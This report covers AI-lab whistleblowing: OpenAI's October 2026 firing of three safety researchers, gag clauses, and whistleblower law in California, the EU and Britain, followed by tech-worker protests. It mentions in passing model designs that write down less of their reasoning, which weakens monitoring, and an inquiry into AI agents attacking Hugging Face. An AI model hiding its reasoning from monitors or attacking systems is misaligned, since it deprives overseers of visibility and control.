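Less than three months after the dismissal, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. Staff had worried about unhealthy attachment to chatbots and about minors seeing sexual material, while investors saw a large risk for a small gain, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects first. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026) notes that the company was also concentrating on business products, the reason it had given for closing its video app Sora. Beiermeister's side won, but investors wanted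 the same outcome, so it is impossible to tell how much the staff's objections counted. The reversal is also not evidence for or against the discrimination complaint.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

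Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that this text gives a rare view of how a model makes decisions and that developers should preserve it. Its co-authors included Wang and leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of July's employee letter adopted.

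In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says he also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt.

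Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, ran the inquiry with Redwood and hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the investigators. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. The investigators had six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

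On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected source. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

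The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, none in writing. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had previously needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

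On 8 October, safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's board and safety bodies. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts under clear rules. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

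OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. An internal memo "strongly" endorsed the letter's recommendations.

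OpenAI later told NPR, without giving details, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. After the Journal's investigation, it spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, again without details. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

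On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

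OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. It may have replied privately or not at all, since a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to respond. Congressman Greg Casar had already found its response to an earlier letter inadequate. In September he called the company's unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning", according to his office.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to abandon outside auditing, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, only two of them seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who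 is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. The new terms partly meet the researchers' request for clear rules, but they also make it hard for an employee to tell an auditor something the company does not want the auditor to hear.

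### Retaliation or a breach of trust?

OpenAI and the three employees it dismissed agree that contact with outside safety researchers played a part in the dismissals. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, partly through that contact. The employees say the contact was part of their job and that the company punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Several facts favour OpenAI's account. It was investigating what it regarded as a real leak, and some of the three had set messages to the suspected source to disappear. Investigators could no longer read those messages, which might have cleared their senders or proved the case against them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but an employer looking for a leak will still find them suspicious. OpenAI had also tolerated harsh public criticism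 from the three, and later went ahead with the auditors they wanted.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals support the researchers' account. If the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, it should be able to say what she did wrong. It said publicly that there was a further breach but did not describe it, so the three could not rebut it. All three were central to the campaigns for slower development, readable reasoning and outside investigation, and OpenAI dismissed them on the same afternoon.

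OpenAI may have innocent reasons for its silence, such as employees' privacy or the secrecy of its model designs. thezvi suggests that the company may also have learned to say less after the explanation it gave Aschenbrenner made it look worse. Aschenbrenner says that in 2024 OpenAI told him exactly which action had led to his firing.

On the public evidence neither account is proven. Most of the evidence that could decide between them is probably in OpenAI's hands:

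- **Balesni's authorisation.** If OpenAI allowed him to talk to Greenblatt, there should be a message or email that says so and sets the limits. Comparing it with the proposal he sent would show whether he exceeded them.
- **The treatment of others.** Security staff questioned more people than the three. If colleagues who had not campaigned on safety used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, that would point to retaliation. If OpenAI dismissed people with no record of criticism for similar conduct, that would count heavily against it.
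- **The timing.** Messages between executives could show whether anyone wanted the three gone before the leak investigation began, or whether the idea first arose from its findings.
- **Wang's requests and the access logs.** These would show whether she asked the company to remove her access and how often she opened the executive's email.
- **The undisclosed breach.** OpenAI could show its findings to a judge or an independent investigator without publishing any secrets.

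OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it already finds troublesome. Balesni seemed unsure himself. He wrote that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. Separately, a lawyer Nolan quoted thought the law probably did not protect the researchers' disclosures.

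Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. No current employee has publicly confirmed this, but employees who are afraid would be unlikely to do so. Their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because the company has not said what the three did, so their former colleagues cannot be sure what to avoid.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

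A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement clause can forbid even criticism based only on public facts. The clause is therefore a much broader restriction on former employees who want to warn about risks.

Until 2024, OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat of this size can work without being carried out, because people who sign and keep quiet give the company no reason to act.

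The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them. OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork, release former employees from it, and never take back vested equity.

In July 2024 whistleblowers said they had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements illegally restricted what people could tell the government. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI on the issue, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). He also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was "stressful for our teams".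 The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the contracts' chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

At Google DeepMind in Britain, some researchers' employment contracts restricted criticism of the company for life. Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over the company's military work, made the restriction public in a BBC interview on 21 October 2026. The same day Andreas Kirsch, who had left for similar reasons, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Kirsch had raised the problem formally in September and says nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence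 Criticism*.

Many colleagues seem not to have known what they had signed. After Liguori's interview, staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one employee doubted that a court would enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

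Google gave way in stages. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer restrict criticism after they leave, though the restriction still applies while they work there. Neither step changed existing contracts, but Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December the company was looking to amend those retroactively too, and credits Liguori's campaign.

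Google does not appear to have announced that amendment yet. Until it does, current staff who want to criticise the company after they leave have only an executive's assurance that it will not enforce the contract against them.

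## Which objections does the law protect?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers involve no illegal act (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). An accountant who finds false entries in the books can report fraud, but an engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing usually has no offence to report.

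The letter made four requests of AI companies. They have come closest to meeting the one about contracts, which asked them to stop forbidding criticism over risks and stop using vested equity as a threat. OpenAI dropped both practices in 2024, and Google has said it will not enforce its British clause against people who leave.

The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel that reports to directors, but the channel need not include regulators or outside experts, and staff cannot check that it is anonymous.

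The letter asked companies to let staff raise concerns with the public and outside experts as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI allowed much of this until October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

The signatories' boldest request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In return, they accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. No large developer appears to have agreed to the request.

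### California's two laws

California's rules matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors. It protects employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. They can tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry. OpenAI employees can now use that last option, because California's attorney general subpoenaed the company around the start of October 2026 over its cybersecurity incidents, as Nolan reported.

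An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages. If the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must give a legitimate reason, according to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024). The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls meagre for companies of this size.

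In September 2025 California added a law specific to AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

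Before SB 53 imposed these duties, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run usually broke no law. Now it may be breaking the law, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5. But employees have little to report if the company's framework is vague, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. "Federal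 authority" may not include members of Congress.

The danger must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A fall in the share price does not count. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the description of a cyberattack, but nothing made public suggests damage near $1 billion. To be protected, an employee who had predicted exactly what happened would probably have needed to argue that something far worse was possible.

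An employee who meets these conditions needs to show only that their disclosure contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, taking into account whether other staff have become afraid to speak. If the employee wins, the judge can also make the developer pay their legal fees.

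Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel and show the reports to directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it. LawAI warns that companies could still work out who wrote a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not forbid them to try. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a warning if no one has broken the law. Outsiders do not yet know how often employees use these rights. The attorney general's first annual summary of their reports is due from January 2027.

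SB 53 does not protect employees who object to military use. The California Legislature excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Neither state law therefore protects a Google engineer in California who discloses a belief that a lawful Pentagon contract will cost lives.

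An employee of the same company in New York may be better protected. New York's general law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than California's laws do. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation because of the report. The directive applies to reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, and breaches of the EU's AI Act are included from 2 August 2026.

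The AI Act makes more conduct illegal, so a limit to illegal acts excludes fewer objections. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Skipping a safety test can therefore be a breach even if the company never promised to run it. The directive also covers conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so, like SB 53, it offers little help to someone who objects to a weapons contract.

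Employees can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Employees can also go public if the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. If the employer then penalises the employee, it has to prove that its action had nothing to do with the report. If it can't, the employee is entitled to compensation. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so someone in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool but would struggle to find a European court that could undo a dismissal in California.

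Britain has protected whistleblowers since 1998 through rules on "protected disclosures", which cover employees, agency workers and some contractors. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The thirteen signatories' complaint that whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts therefore applies much less to British law.

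British law attaches more conditions to protection as the audience widens. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief just described. To tell a regulator on an official list, the worker must also believe that the allegation is substantially true and that the matter is within that regulator's remit. No regulator on the list appears to be responsible for AI safety as such. To tell anyone else, including a newspaper, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the choice of recipient must be reasonable. The worker must also normally have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for an exceptionally serious failure.

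Under British law, a worker dismissed for making a protected disclosure can claim uncapped compensation, and can ask a tribunal within seven days of dismissal to keep them on pay until the hearing. The law also voids any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. The lifelong ban on criticism in some DeepMind contracts therefore could not lawfully have stopped a protected disclosure, though an employee who had read only the contract would not have known that.

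### What changes when a developer lists its shares

US securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. Parts of that law also apply to companies whose shares are not publicly traded. Since 2011, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule has barred anyone from obstructing reports of possible violations to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint about such agreements at OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares.

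The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission from retaliation and entitles those fired for reporting to double back pay. Whistleblowers can also receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who complains only inside the company.

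Once a company's shares are publicly traded, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 closes that gap. It protects employees, including those of the company's contractors, who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Employees who face retaliation can win their job back, along with back pay and compensation for other losses. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The Supreme Court made clear in 2024 that they need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

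Alphabet and Meta have been subject to these rules for years, and Anthropic joined them with its listing in November 2026. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and an employee learns that it skipped a test. Federal law protects the employee for telling a manager that the statement may have misled shareholders. That protection doesn't cover saying only that the untested model could hurt people, so whether the employee is protected might depend on how they word an email.

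### The bill in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers but only for government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explained in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They support Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, which would apply the same standard to private AI companies.

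The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could take these reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. It offers no reward for reporting and does not appear to protect disclosures to the press or outside researchers.

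Congress has not passed the Act. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach to the defence bill. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. Coons is a Democrat, so the proposal may continue in the new Congress even if this bill fails.

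Congress has not overridden California's law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out.

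The proposed FRONTIER Act would set federal safety duties for developers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's original text would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that the office of its co-author Lori Trahan said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stand.

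The bill's original wording does not mention retaliation, but it could still weaken protection for California's whistleblowers. Most of them are protected only when they report a broken rule, and the bill might remove the state rules whose violation they would report. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so they would still be protected if they reported breaches of any federal duties that replaced those rules. Their protection would then depend heavily on whether the federal duties were as strict.

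### One skipped test, three recipients

In this hypothetical case, a large developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Executives skip the test to meet a launch date. An engineer on the product team has seen the emails about the decision, reasonably believes it is dangerous, and tells one person outside the company. The company finds out and dismisses the engineer.

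| Hypothetical disclosure | Does the law protect an engineer in California? | And one in London? | And one in Paris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. To the state attorney general** (in Europe, to a regulator) | Yes, because breaking the framework breaks SB 53 | Probably, if a regulator on the official list is responsible for the danger | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that the omission breaches the AI Act |
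| **B. To an outside safety research group** | No | Possibly, if the engineer had already told the employer and the choice of group was reasonable | Only if it meets the conditions for going public |
| **C. To a newspaper** | No | Possibly, on the same conditions and without payment | Yes, if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent |

In California, the result of disclosure A depends on the one sentence in the company's framework that promises this test. Without it, the engineer would have no violation to report. A safety researcher could still warn of a catastrophic risk, but an engineer on the product team is probably not a covered employee.

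For disclosures B and C, the company could fire the Californian engineer and might also sue over trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity to people who pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to people who give them to a research group or a reporter. The engineer's safest course would be to see a lawyer before speaking to anyone else outside the company.

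If the company had hired the research group as an auditor and told the engineer to cooperate, Disclosure B would have been part of the engineer's job. The dispute would then be over what the company had permitted, which is roughly what OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about.

### Should the law protect disclosure to outside experts?

Just after the OpenAI dismissals became public, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, said that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected, Nolan reported. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement until more facts came out.

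Bullock's comment gave no reasons for that opinion, but there are good ones. A private group has no public duty to protect secrets. It may have ties to a rival developer, and it cannot compel a company to do anything. If the law protected disclosure to any group that calls itself a safety organisation, a company could hardly punish a real leak of its model designs.

The opposing argument is that outside experts are often the only people who can judge the danger. The researchers OpenAI dismissed argued that nobody can develop advanced AI safely unless its builders can work closely with independent experts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They also said OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on such expertise. An attorney general's office may not know whether an odd pattern in a model's reasoning is harmless or alarming. LawAI itself wrote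 that California's agencies need specialised help to assess these reports.

This argument supports giving regulators access to experts, but it does not by itself show that employees should be free to choose their own. The two positions are still fairly close, because a law can name outside groups as official recipients. Britain's list already includes a charity, the NSPCC, for concerns about child welfare. California could likewise name a few research groups, require them to keep trade secrets confidential and protect employees who report to them. That would address most of the worry about leaks and come close to providing the independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. It would not protect a researcher who chose a recipient privately, and Bullock is probably right that the law should not.

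Before SB 53, California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning legal protection for people who test a company's models. SB 53 included the whistleblower protection but gave evaluators no protection from retaliation.

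### When employees protest together

American employees who act as a group have a protection separate from whistleblower law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. An employer that dismisses someone for using this right may have to reinstate them with back pay, but it pays no fine. The employee must file a charge within six months.

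An action is "concerted" if employees take it together, or if one of them speaks for others or tries to start a group effort. An engineer who emails the chief executive about a purely personal grievance is acting alone. If the engineer drafts the email with two colleagues, or uses it to ask colleagues to join in, the action is concerted whether or not it succeeds.

The condition that is harder to meet is "mutual aid or protection", because the action has to concern the employees' own interests as employees. Pay, hours, workload and danger at work all count. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may also appeal to lawmakers and the public on matters that affect them as workers, but that such appeals lose protection when their link to the employees' jobs becomes too weak.

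The law often does not protect protests about what a product does to other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that two nurses were not protected when they called a state hotline because a nursing home was dangerously hot for its residents, since they had acted for the residents and not to improve their own working conditions. Workers can also lose protection by attacking the product itself. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets disparaging their station's programmes during a pay dispute, because the leaflets did not mention the dispute.

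By this reasoning, a petition asking Google to refuse a military contract may well be unprotected. A petition asking it not to punish staff who decline military work has a much better chance of protection, because it concerns their own assignments and jobs. A letter against gag clauses or dismissals has a better chance for the same reason, and employees can even send it to a newspaper, which no Californian whistleblower can safely do. A petition that combines both kinds of demand is harder to classify, so employees who want protection have reason to state plainly how the issue affects their own work.

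The board has had chances to decide how this applies to technology companies. In late 2019 Google dismissed five employees active in workplace campaigns. The board's prosecutors accused it of illegally dismissing two of them, and in 2021 made the same accusation about the other three, who had opposed Google's work with US border authorities. But the board itself does not appear to have ruled on whether the law protected that protest.

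Google dismissed about 50 more people after sit-ins in April 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and many of them filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2025 over protests about its own work for Israel's military. The board does not appear to have ruled on either group's dismissals. For most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases, which may explain part of the delay. Even if the board decides that the protests count as "mutual aid", the law might not protect everyone who was dismissed, because employees who occupy an office and refuse to leave can lose protection for how they protested, whatever their cause.

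## When has collective protest changed a company's decision?

Since 2018, a few technology companies have dropped or limited a military or police contract after their staff protested, but others have kept theirs. Google made the best-known of these concessions, which lasted less than seven years.

### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

In 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department's Project Maven to build software that could recognise objects in drone footage. After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, Google employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the number of signatures as 3,000, and *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 4,000. Both figures may have been right at different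 times, because the petition kept gaining names for weeks. Even the higher figure is under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

In April executives debated the contract in front of staff with some of the employees who had written the petition, but this did not settle the dispute. About a dozen employees resigned. Nine influential cloud engineers, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines that hold government data and all others. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure contracts.

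In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract expire the following year. A week later it published a set of AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the petitioners got less than the complete ban they had asked for.

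Boag and colleagues value the Maven contract at $9 million, but The Intercept reported, citing internal emails, that Google hoped it would eventually be worth as much as $250 million a year. Many people also saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew from the JEDI bidding in October 2018, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

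Disputes at Google continued after it adopted the principles. In August 2018 staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and started another petition. Belfield reports that two of them complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data-analysis company Palantir, which now has a Maven contract worth up to about $1.3 billion. Google also returned to military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it removed its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said six years earlier that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet". He and the Google executive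 James Manyika now wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law but do not rule out weapons or surveillance.

The protest kept Google out of some military AI work for several years. It probably did much less to slow the Pentagon, which could buy from other companies.

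### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. That October, more than 90 employees at Google and 300 at Amazon backed an anonymous letter in The Guardian calling on both companies to withdraw. Staff and outside groups then built a lasting campaign, No Tech for Apartheid.

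A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from shutting off services under boycott pressure or denying them to particular government bodies. Google would have had to break the contract to meet the protesters' demand, whereas it could end its work on Maven by letting that contract expire.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where some occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. The organisers put the total at more than 50 and said it included bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption. Pichai told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

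Google also said that the contract did not cover military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But TIME had reported days earlier on a draft contract in which Google charged Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting. Neither Google nor Amazon withdrew from Nimbus.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. By August they had received no meaningful response, according to TIME.

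### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had a three-year, $133 million contract with Israel's defence ministry. Staff in a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

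In April 2025, two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary events. The company dismissed one and cut short the notice period of the other, who had already resigned. In May, it said internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It dismissed another employee that month for interrupting a speech by chief executive Satya Nadella.

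On 6 August The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review. Later that month protesters set up a camp at its headquarters, where police arrested 18 people, and seven protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Not all of them were employees. Microsoft dismissed four more people.

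On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. The change met only a small part of the campaign's demands. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, and The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon.

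Smith thanked The Guardian and gave the protesters no credit. But the newspaper had relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Some employees may have achieved more as sources than their colleagues did by occupying an office, although the protests had made the subject harder for executives to ignore.

### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Participants and tactics | Contract value | Company's response | What remained |
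|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signatures, about 12 resignations, 9 engineers refusing a task | $9 million, with hopes of far more | Let the contract lapse and published limits | Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance in 2025 |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Change the handling of sexual harassment | About 20,000 people in a one-day walkout | None | Ended forced arbitration for employees | US law has let workers take harassment claims to court since 2022 |
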